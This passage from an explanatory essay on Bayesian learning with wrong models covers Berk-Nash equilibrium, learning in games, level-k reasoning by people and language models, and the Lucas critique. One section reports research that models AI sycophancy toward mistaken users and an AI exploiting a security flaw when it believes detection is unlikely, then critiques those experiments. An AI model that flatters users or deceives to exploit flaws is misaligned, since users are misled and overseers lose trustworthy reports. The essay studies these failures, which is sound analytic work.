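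If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, beliefs may never settle, as Berk showed with an example. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. The odds in favour of 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of 12 heads makes the agent favour 0.6 by 130 to 1, and a lead of 12 tails makes it favour 0.4 just as strongly. Both leads will occur again and again, so the agent will keep moving from one near-certainty to the other.

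### When actions shape the evidence

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent bets. In many other situations, what an agent does affects what it observes, so a false belief can lead to actions that produce evidence for that belief. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined the situations in which this process comes to rest. An agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

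- Its action is the best one, given its belief.
- Its belief gives probability only to the hypotheses closest to the truth, judged by the evidence that this action produces.

In a game, every player has to meet both conditions. The second condition barely restricts beliefs about actions the agent never takes, since those actions produce no evidence. A Nash equilibrium replaces this condition with the requirement that beliefs are correct. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

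In one of their examples, an instructor sees a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and then sees the student perform again. Both performances vary randomly around the same average, and the comments have no effect. Students who start badly therefore tend to improve, and those who start well tend to get worse, which is known as regression to the mean. The instructor doesn't allow for this, and believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the comment and some random variation.

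Suppose the instructor starts by praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. Measured in standard deviations, criticised students then improve by 0.80 on average, and praised students get worse by 0.80. The instructor concludes that criticism is better than praise by 1.60. If unfair criticism damages the instructor's reputation by 2 for each standard deviation by which the criticised performance was above average, the instructor will think it worthwhile to criticise anyone up to 0.80 above average. This changes which students receive praise, and so changes the instructor's estimates. The process stops when the instructor criticises everyone less than 0.88 above average, or 81% of students. By then the instructor believes that criticism adds 0.33 and praise takes away 1.43, and both figures match what happens to the students on average.

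Sometimes learning never settles on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2, the seller sells 34 units on average, for a revenue of 68, and at 10 only 2 units, for a revenue of 20. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but underestimates how steeply. If the seller always charges 2, the line that best fits the sales predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller switches. If the seller always charges 10, the best-fitting lines predict a revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so the seller switches back. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36, charges 10 in the other, and believes that both prices earn the same.

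### The overconfident worker

A wrong belief about one thing can also distort what an agent learns about another. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes a worker who is certain that they are more able than they really are. The worker's output depends on their ability, their circumstances (such as how good their teammates are), and how well their decisions suit those circumstances.

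For example, suppose the worker's ability and the team's quality are both 10. The worker decides how much to rely on the team, and the right amount equals the team's quality. Output is ability plus team quality, minus 0.8 for each point by which the worker relies on the team too much or too little. The worker can produce at most 20, but is certain that their own ability is 11.

At first the worker judges the team correctly, relies on it by the right amount and expects an output of 21. The average turns out to be 20. Since the worker is sure of their own ability, the team must be worse than they thought, and a team quality of 9.44 would explain the result. The worker then relies on the team less, which lowers output, and the lower output seems to show that the team is worse still. If the worker keeps to each decision for much longer than the one before, so that the latest results dominate,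 their beliefs change as follows:

| Adjustments made | Believed quality of team | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 9.44 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 8.95 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 8.51 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 6.54 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The worker overestimated their ability by 1 and ended up losing 4. Their freedom to act on what they learned caused the whole loss. If a manager had fixed how much the worker relied on the team, the worker would have stopped at 9.44 and output would have stayed at 20.

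Heidhues and colleagues proved that the worker ends up further from the truth when mistakes cause larger losses. To explain the larger losses, the worker has to rate the team lower. If each point of mismatch caused a loss of 0.5, the worker would rate the team at 8 and lose 1 in total. If it caused a loss of 0.9, the worker would rate the team at 0 and lose 9.

Underconfidence does much less damage. A worker who believed their ability was 9 would be pleasantly surprised and would overrate the team. But the resulting mistakes would lower output, which would lower the worker's opinion of the team. This worker would settle on a team quality of 10.56 and lose only 0.44.

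An overconfident worker may also give up too early. Someone who has come to expect 16 would leave for a job worth 18, although a realistic worker would stay and produce 20. But overconfidence is harmless in the long run if the right decision depends only on the combined ability of the worker and the team. The worker underrates the team by as much as they overrate themselves, so they get the total right.

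The theory has some experimental support. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and letting them experiment to gather new information sometimes made things worse.

### A tiny error and a large change of mind

Several hypotheses often fit the evidence equally well, and Berk's theorem doesn't determine which of them an agent will come to believe. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) found that when agents consider a continuous range of hypotheses, the answer depends on how many other hypotheses near each one fit almost as well.

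Jin's main example is a worker whose career has gone nowhere. The worker's model has two numbers between 0 and 1, one for ability and one for circumstances. The results fit perfectly if ability is zero, whatever the circumstances are, so blaming oneself corresponds to a whole edge of the square of possible combinations. Blaming circumstances also fits, but only at a single point, where the worker has some ability and circumstances exactly cancel it out.

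After t observations, the combinations that still seem plausible are mostly within about 1/√t of a perfect fit. They form a strip along the edge, with an area proportional to 1/√t, and a disc around the point, with an area proportional to 1/t. Every hundredfold increase in observations makes the strip 10 times larger relative to the disc, so the worker ends up blaming themselves. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the explanation that needs fewer coincidences, even if the agent has no initial preference for simplicity.

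The worker can still end up blaming circumstances if small departures from the exact combination hardly affect the results, because many nearby combinations then fit almost perfectly. Jin starts from a case like this, in which the worker's model is correct, and adds a small error. The worker now assumes that a mismatch between ability and circumstances can only bring a penalty, but in fact receives a slight reward. The same two explanations fit best, but combinations near the exact one fit less well than before, and the worker switches to self-blame. This happens however small the error is.

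The switch is proved only in the limit of unlimited evidence. A rough calculation from Jin's formulas suggests that an error of size τ starts to matter only after about 1/τ² observations, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01 and a million for an error of 0.001. Beyond that point, a millionfold increase in evidence still shifts the odds by a factor of only about ten. So a tiny error of this kind does little harm to an agent with an ordinary amount of evidence. But an agent can't assume that an almost correct model will eventually lead to almost correct beliefs.

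### Sycophancy and deception in AI systems

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. It argues that some persistent faults in language models are sensible responses to a wrong model of the world, which would explain why further training on rewards often fails to remove them.

One such fault is sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. In this account, an AI system that seeks approval can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Its model has a single parameter, θ, which is the probability that agreeing wins approval. The model sets the probability that correcting wins approval to 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world in which users usually approve of both responses, or of neither.

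Suppose agreeing really wins approval 60% of the time and correcting 90% of the time. A system that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, concludes that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. A system that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and goes on correcting. Both are in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. With other approval rates, the system behaves differently:

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | System with the one-number model | System with a correct model |
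|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 90% | Keeps doing either one | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |
| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |

The system with the one-number model is guaranteed to be honest only if correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing wins it less than half the time. It isn't enough to reward correcting more than agreeing. Xu and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. In that case, the system confuses fluency with accuracy rather than agreement with honesty.

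They explain deception by a system's mistaken beliefs about the risk of getting caught. Suppose a system can report honestly for a sure 10 points, or exploit a security flaw, which earns 100 points if nobody notices and loses 100 if somebody does. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. If the system can't believe that this chance is above 10%, and the true chance is 90%, it expects to gain 80 points each time and actually loses 80 on average. It still keeps exploiting the flaw, because 10% is the closest hypothesis it has. A system whose beliefs can range from 10% to 60% would learn to stop. But once it reports honestly every time, it gets no further evidence about the risk, and any belief in that range fits what it then observes.

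### What the experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested both accounts on six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. In the sycophancy test, a model repeatedly chose whether to agree with a false statement, such as that the earth is flat, and received a score of 0 or 1 after each choice. The researchers tried 100 combinations of approval rates. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see its ten most recent choices and scores.

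The results broadly matched the table. When correcting the user usually won approval and agreeing did not, the models nearly always corrected. When both responses usually won approval, some runs ended in agreement and others in correction. When neither did, the models switched between the two most often.

In the deception test, the researchers used written instructions to give the models beliefs about the risk of getting caught. Models told that the risk was below 10% exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when getting caught was certain. Models told that it was above 90% almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models told to estimate the risk from experience, but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%, exploited the flaw some of the time. They did so less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop completely.

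The deception test provides little support for the theory. The instructions for the overconfident models included the words "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so their failure to learn may show only that they followed instructions. The instructions for the pessimistic models also made safety their highest priority, which changed their goal as well as their beliefs.

The sycophancy test is better because its instructions didn't include a belief about which response would win approval. But the researchers didn't measure what the models believed, and a much simpler explanation predicts a similar pattern. An agent with no model of users, which just repeats a response after approval and changes it after disapproval, will also stick to one response when both usually win approval and keep switching when both usually don't.

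Both tests also differ greatly from the process the theory is meant to explain. Real sycophancy is thought to arise mainly in training, which changes a language model's parameters over a vast number of examples. In these tests, the parameters stayed fixed, and the language model had two options and a memory of ten rounds. The experiments show that language models can behave as the theory predicts in small games, but not that a wrong model of the world causes sycophancy or deception in ordinary use, let alone that these faults are inevitable.

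### Shaping the model as well as the rewards

Xu and colleagues propose that developers shape what an AI system can believe, as well as what it is rewarded for. They call this subjective model engineering. For example, a developer could give a system a separate component that assesses risk and can't give an estimate below a set minimum. Developers could also train systems on more examples of failure and caution, or find and remove the parts of a network that represent overconfident beliefs.

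They present the pessimistic system as safe whatever the true risk is, but in their game this holds only for the payoffs they chose. Suppose the reward for exploiting the flaw rose from 100 to 2,000. A system that believed the risk was 90% would then expect 0.1 × 2,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 110 points from exploiting, compared with 10 from reporting. The minimum would have to rise with the reward, and the developer may not know in advance how large the reward will be.

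Rewards also matter more than Xu and colleagues suggest. If the penalty for getting caught were 1,000 instead of 100, a system that believed the risk was 10% would expect to lose 10 points by exploiting the flaw, so it would report the flaw instead.

The pessimistic system has a false model too. When there is no risk, it gives up 90 points every round and never learns that the risk is absent. That loss is worthwhile if the developer never wants the action, such as deceiving people, but less so if the same pessimism spreads to harmless actions that only look risky. Pessimism is still useful as an addition to rewards, because a system whose model leaves out the relevant risk may learn the wrong lesson no matter how many times it fails.

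### Would a sensible agent notice?

The obvious objection to all these examples is that a sensible agent would notice its model failing. The agent with the coin expects about 60 heads in every 100 tosses and gets about 50. If the chance of heads were 0.6, the probability of getting at most 50 heads in 100 tosses would be less than 3%, and the probability of getting at most 200 in 400 tosses would be less than 1 in 10,000.

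This kind of test is called model checking. The agent asks how surprising the evidence would be if its favoured hypothesis were true, and looks for a new model if the evidence would be very surprising. Bayes' rule doesn't include this step. It only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so a very poor hypothesis can come out as the most probable if the others are worse. An agent that checks its model therefore has to be willing to doubt the whole list, and the coin agent would soon have reason to doubt its own.

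The overconfident worker is harder to help. Heidhues and colleagues imagine the worker, after settling down, going back over the results to work out how much of each was due to luck. In the long run, the pattern of luck exactly matches what it should have been. In the example above, the worker expects 16 and gets 16, so there is nothing to explain.

The worker could expose the error by relying on the team as much as they did at first. The model predicts an output of 12, because in it the team is only half as good as that decision requires, but the real output would be 20. The worker expects to lose 4 points from this experiment and learn nothing new, so they have no reason to try it. Heidhues and colleagues show that the check would fail if something forced the worker to keep varying their decisions.

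Old records might also help, since the worker once relied on the team that much and produced 20. But later results outnumber those early ones, so the early results would barely affect a check of the whole history. The worker would have to look at the early results separately.

Heidhues and colleagues refer to Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein for a fuller study of when people discover that their models are wrong. Whether people discover this depends largely on what they pay attention to. An agent with limited attention or memory has good reason to keep only the information that matters for its decisions, but it must use its model to judge what matters. If the model is wrong, the agent may discard the information that would reveal the error.

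Suppose we replace the fair coin with a device that alternates between heads and tails. An agent that believes the tosses are independent has no use for their order, so it may record only the totals. If its hypotheses include a 0.5 chance of heads, the totals will fit that hypothesis perfectly, and the agent will never notice that it could have predicted every toss.

The instructor could make a similar mistake. Their model predicts that criticism helps every student by the same amount. In reality, a student who starts two standard deviations below average improves by 2, and one who starts 0.2 below improves by only 0.2. A chart of second performances against first ones would show this. But an instructor who only wants to know whether criticism works would record the average improvement, which agrees with the model.

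Every agent's model leaves something out, and enough evidence will expose a flaw in any of them, so checking everything isn't the answer. An agent that believed a coin was fair, when its chance of heads was 0.501, would have strong evidence against its belief after a few million tosses, but few bets would depend on the difference. A failed check also doesn't supply a better model. The agent with the coin can find one by allowing every chance of heads from 0 to 1, but the worker would have to doubt the one belief they never question.

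## When the world contains other agents with models of their own

The overconfident worker never found out how good the team was, even though the team's quality stayed the same throughout. Real teammates would have been learning about the worker too. Once they noticed that the worker relied on them less, they might have worked harder or given up, and the worker's past observations would have become a poor guide to what they did next.

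People are harder to model than objects because what a person does may depend on what they expect others to do, and so on what they think others expect of them. Unlike a biased coin, an opponent might change their behaviour once somebody has learned to predict it.

### Learning to predict each other

Even so, agents can sometimes learn to predict each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who face the same game repeatedly. A player's strategy gives their next move, or the probability of each move, for every possible history of play. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply to what they expect the others to do.

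A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the other players use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually predict future play accurately. Since these players also choose the best response to their predictions, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

A small grain is enough because each observation multiplies the odds, as it did for the agent with the coin. If every move is twice as likely under the true strategy as under the alternatives, the true strategy's probability rises from one in a million to about one half in 20 rounds.

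Having a grain of truth in the first place is much harder, because the other players are learning too. A player's list of hypotheses has to include the behaviour of someone who is learning about that player. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a simple case that meets this requirement, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

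Suppose each player thinks the other plans to cooperate until a certain round, or forever, but will defect permanently once either player defects. A player who expects the other to stop cooperating in round 10 does best to stop in round 9. That is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's actual strategy is among those the other considers possible. The two either cooperate forever or, after some round, both defect forever.

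The example no longer works if we add tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who thinks the other may be using tit for tat could do best to defect once and then try cooperating again, which no strategy on the list does. A learner usually has to be more complicated than the players it has hypotheses about, which is a problem when those players are also learners.

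### Why rational players may never learn

Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that, in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever they believe at the start.

In the game of matching pennies, A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can predict the other's next move, but each can know the other's probabilities exactly, which is all that good prediction requires here.

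Foster and Young then change the prizes. B buys A an ice cream cone if both choose heads and a milkshake if both choose tails. If the coins differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who chose heads. Each player knows how much they like these things but not how much the other does. For players who care only about the current round, the argument runs as follows:

1. If A is confident that B will choose tails, A's best reply is to choose tails for certain.
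2. If B predicts A well, B expects tails and chooses heads, so A's prediction was wrong.
3. Every other pair of definite choices fails in the same way. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.
4. A rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to them. If B thinks A will choose heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes have to make heads and tails exactly equal at 0.127, and not at 0.128.
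5. B's predictions depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten rounds can go in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so B has at most that many possible predictions for round 11. If B's tastes come at random from a continuous range, the chance that they exactly fit one of these predictions is zero.

So in every round, at least one of the players is predicting badly.

Players who care about the future can use more complicated strategies, so Foster and Young needed a longer proof for this case. If both players predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect to gain much from the other. If one player's next move were nearly certain, the other could predict it and win, so both would have to choose at random for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact ties, which have probability zero.

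The theorem applies to games like matching pennies, in which somebody always gains by being unpredictable. Two drivers who want to pass each other safely have no reason to mislead each other and can learn which side to expect. Even in matching pennies, an onlooker may find regularities that the players can't use. If each player responds only to the other's average behaviour so far, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach their equilibrium values, even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

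The players' hypotheses can easily lack a grain of truth. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and is willing to consider any bias. Each player's best reply is nearly always a definite choice, heads in some rounds and tails in others, so neither behaves like a coin. Each player's model is therefore misspecified, because the other player is using a model of their own to choose a best reply.

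The proof also assumes that players respond to any difference in value, however small. The players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* are only almost rational. They tolerate very small losses, so they can choose at random between options that aren't exactly tied, and the impossibility theorem doesn't cover them. They also test their hypotheses about each other against recent moves and replace those that fail, and similar checking would have helped the agent with the coin.

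### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues kept the players fully rational and looked for a large set of strategies that includes the best replies to the strategies in it. They gave every player access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do.

Each question to the oracle is whether a certain program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The program may itself consult the oracle, which would normally lead to a contradiction. For example, a program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output whichever is less likely according to the oracle, like the box that flashes red when someone feeds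 it the prediction "green".

The random answers remove the contradiction. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

The solution is the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. This set includes every strategy an ordinary computer can carry out. It also includes the best replies of players who are unsure which of these strategies the others are using, because such players can ask the oracle what the others are likely to do, even if the others are asking the same about them. Every player can therefore have a grain of truth, meaning that their beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use.

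Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) completed and extended this result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They proved that Bayesian players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game that they know. In an unknown game, a Bayesian player may avoid an action that it believes could do lasting harm, and so never find out that the action is safe. Players then need a method that explores more, such as Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

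Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the payoffs have to be computable and so can't come from a continuous range. The oracle also has to assign probabilities to programs that never finish, and it can choose them so that the two moves in matching pennies have exactly equal value.

A major drawback of this solution is that no program can do everything a reflective oracle does. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right ones, but there is no way to compute how close they are. The method of Leike and colleagues covers more questions, at a higher precision, with each step. For the first ten questions, at a precision of about a thousandth, there are already more than 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. All the players also have to share one oracle, which is like agreeing in advance on how to break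 every tie.

Reflective oracles show that fully rational players could have consistent models of one another, but they don't give real agents a practical way to build such models. Real agents often can't even compute the equilibria of ordinary games in a reasonable time.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

When people reason about what others expect, they stop after a limited number of steps. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes a 1936 passage in which the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average choice. A clever reader would pick the faces they expected most people to expect others to pick, rather than the faces they liked best or the ones they thought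 most people liked. Keynes believed that some people carried this reasoning to a fourth or fifth degree, or further.

Economists use a guessing game to study how people reason about each other's reasoning. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to the target, two-thirds of the average, wins. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7, and there is no reason to guess higher. If everyone realises this, the target can't be above 44.4. Another step lowers the limit to 29.6, and so on towards 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

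Level-k models describe players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, so they guess two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

In a cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the share of people at level h, and s_h is what they guess, a level-k player guesses

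s_k = (2/3) × [f(0)s₀ + … + f(k−1)s_(k−1)] / [f(0) + … + f(k−1)].

The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, which has only one adjustable number, the average level. If the average is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. They expect an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and so guess 26.7. The two models give these guesses:

| Level | Level-k model | Cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5 |
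|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

A level-10 player in the level-k model guesses almost 0, because they expect everyone else to be at level 9. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-10 player knows that few others reason nearly as far, and guesses about 22. In both models, players assign zero probability to meeting someone who thinks as deeply as they do, so two players at the same level lack a grain of truth about each other.

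### What people guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with 67 people in four groups. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round got about $13. The average first guess was 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody guessed 0, and only 6% guessed below 10.

A level-2 guess of 22.2 would have missed this target by 2.3, compared with 8.8 for level 1 and 9.7 for level 3. The equilibrium guess of 0 would have missed by 24.5, which is almost as bad as guessing 50. Nagel also had groups guess half of the average instead of two-thirds. Their first guesses averaged 27.1, so the target was 13.5, and the level-2 guess of 12.5 was again the closest.

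The levels only roughly describe what people did. Almost half of the first guesses were near the level-1 or level-2 numbers, and no more than 10% were at level 3 or above, but many fell between levels. About 10% of people guessed above 67, though such a guess can never do better than 67.

The median guess in the four groups fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Nagel found little sign that people had learned to think more deeply. The most common depth, measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, remained two steps in every round. Most people seem to have followed a simpler rule. If their last guess had been too high relative to the average before it, they guessed lower relative to the new average, and if it had been too low, they guessed higher. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule.

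The best depth of reasoning therefore depends on the other players and on how many there are. Someone who can prove that 0 is the only equilibrium still has to estimate how many of the others will guess 0. With only two players, the lower guess is always closer to two-thirds of the average, so 0 can't lose, however deeply the other player reasons.

Deep thinkers can also misjudge others because they notice some people more than others. In *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) modelled players who mostly notice people close to their own level, as they might on a leaderboard that shows only nearby ranks. Suppose the average level is 1.5, but players pay half as much attention to someone for each level that person is below them. In their model, everyone then plays as if the average level were 3. The target in the guessing game would be 21.6. Level-3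 players would guess 20.6 and beat the deepest thinkers, who would guess about 16.

### How deeply language models reason

Language models tend to guess lower than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18, compared with about 37 for people. A guess of 18 is between levels 2 and 3, and would have missed Nagel's first-round target by 6.5, almost three times as much as a level-2 guess.

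These low guesses may not come from step-by-step reasoning. The guessing game appears in decades of published research, which language models have probably seen in training, so a model may have memorized the theoretical answer, 0. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tried to avoid this problem by designing one new game and changing three known ones. They also made sure that each level of reasoning led to a different move, which doesn't happen in every game. For example, if two people claim shares of a pile and each person's best reply is to claim whatever the other leaves, a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

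In one of their games, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level 0 player asks for 70, a level 1 player for 68, a level 2 player for 66, and a level 10 player for 50. In the new game, five players sit in a ring, and the correct moves for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't find them by subtracting the same number each time.

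The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, they described the opponent's depth in words. In the other, the model had to work out the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows how often the models made exactly the right move when the past moves were least random.

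| Game | Sonnet 4.6, told the depth | Other three models, told the depth | All four models, inferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49.0% | 88.5–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring of five players | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| Auction in which losers pay too | 54.0% | 87.5–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Dividing 20 units | 49.0% | 83.5–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

Three of the models were usually right even at high levels when they knew the opponent's depth, although Gemma got worse at levels 9 and 10. Sonnet was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time, but above level 4 it tended to stop one step too early. It usually calculated each step correctly but took the wrong number of steps.

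Inferring the depth was much harder in two of the games, but the scores may exaggerate the models' weakness. Under the researchers' payoffs and formula for random variation, a level-1 opponent makes its intended move about 96% of the time in the first game, but only about 41% of the time when dividing 20 units. In that game, players get what they ask for if their claims total 20 or less. Otherwise the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. The level-1 opponent intends to ask for 19, so the answer counted as correct was 18, but the opponent often asks for less than 19. Against its actual mixture of moves, asking for 18 earns 5.9 on average, while asking for 15 earns 10.5. A model that chose the best reply to the moves it saw would have scored zero on that question.

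The models were right more often when their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice. Sonnet was right 40% of the time when it did this and 19% when it didn't, and the gap was smaller for the other models. This is weak evidence that such reasoning helps, because the models may have used it more often on easier questions. Sonnet mentioned the opponent's thinking in only 6% of cases, much less often than the others, yet was no less accurate overall.

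### Models that don't adjust

An agent can also learn about others by playing with them repeatedly. Teo tested how well open models do this, using 360 combinations of size, settings and instructions across Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The repeated game was a public goods game with ten rounds. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 tokens but earns the group 1.6. People typically start by giving about half of their tokens and then give less. In the data Teo used, from 96 people, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

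When Teo told the largest model how much the others were giving, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token from them, much as people do. But in repeated play it didn't lower its contributions over time, and it almost always gave its usual amount even in a round known to be the last. Teo concludes that each model has a fixed level of reasoning, which it recalls for a type of game and doesn't update.

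The public goods game is a poor test of this conclusion. A selfish player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so levels 1, 2 and 3 all make the same choice. Steady contributions may show a fixed willingness to cooperate rather than a fixed depth of reasoning. The guessing game is a better measure of depth, but Teo's models played it only once. Bigger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 nearly every time. Each model also concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses are spread out.

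The Qwen 2.5 models were old by 2026, and Teo cites another study in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round. Even the four models Zhang and Sarkar tested were no longer among the strongest by the end of that year, so the results may underestimate how well the newest systems can infer what others will do.

Thinking more steps ahead doesn't always help two agents coordinate. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with people on all 144 types of game in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes. Eighteen of these games have two equilibria, and the players have to arrive at the same one. People did so in 47–53% of pairings, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS in 44–56%. The other language models, which were dense networks that use all their parameters at every step, did so in 17–33%.

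### Expecting too much of people

An AI system that expects people to be more rational than they are will plan for choices they don't make. A self-driving car might pull out because it expects the approaching driver to think it through and slow down, when that driver hasn't thought about it. Researchers who use language models in place of human participants would get misleading results for the same reason. In a game where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, if the models guess 18 on average and people guess 37, the simulated experiment predicts a target of 12 instead of about 25.

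Zhang and Sarkar found a related mistake. When models had to infer from past moves that an opponent was at level 0, they usually identified the opponent's behaviour correctly. The right reply then took only one step of reasoning, but the models went several steps further, as if the opponent were more sophisticated.

Assuming that people are naive would be no better. In Nagel's first round, a level-1 guess missed the target by almost as much as a level-3 guess. A constant guess of 18 would have been too low in the first round but too high in every group by the third. An agent needs to keep estimating how the others behave and to allow for differences among them. The cognitive hierarchy model shows that an agent can do this without limiting its own reasoning. The model's deepest thinkers guess about 22, which would have been as close to Nagel's first-round target as the level-2 guess was.

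To find out whether AI systems can make such estimates, researchers have to test them against people's actual behaviour. In one test in *BehaviorBench* (2026), models play the guessing game against people's recorded guesses. A model that always plays the equilibrium should do badly while people are still guessing high.

Recorded games between people may still be a poor guide to how people play against AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played guessing games for a £3 prize and expected language models to be rational. That expectation gives people a reason to guess lower than they would against other people. An AI system that had learned from games among people would then guess too high, because it would not account for what people believe about AI.

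## When people respond to the model that describes them

A government or a bank has to predict how thousands or millions of people will behave. It can't work out each person's reasoning, as a player in a two-person game might try to do with an opponent, so it relies on patterns in past behavior. Those patterns can change when it acts on them.

### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s many economists thought governments could accept higher inflation in exchange for lower unemployment. Unemployment had tended to be lower when wages and prices were rising faster, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Large statistical models of the economy included this pattern, and their simulations implied that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation.

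In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such simulations were no guide to policy, however well the models fitted past data. The argument runs as follows:

1. A statistical model of an economy summarises the decisions of people and firms.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect, for example about prices and taxes.
3. A new policy gives people reason to expect something different.
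4. So a new policy changes their decisions, and relations estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

Lucas illustrated this with businesses that each see only the price in their own market. When that price rises, a business can't tell whether local demand has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which isn't. It assumes that a surprising rise is partly local, and produces somewhat more. Across the whole economy,

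output above normal = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

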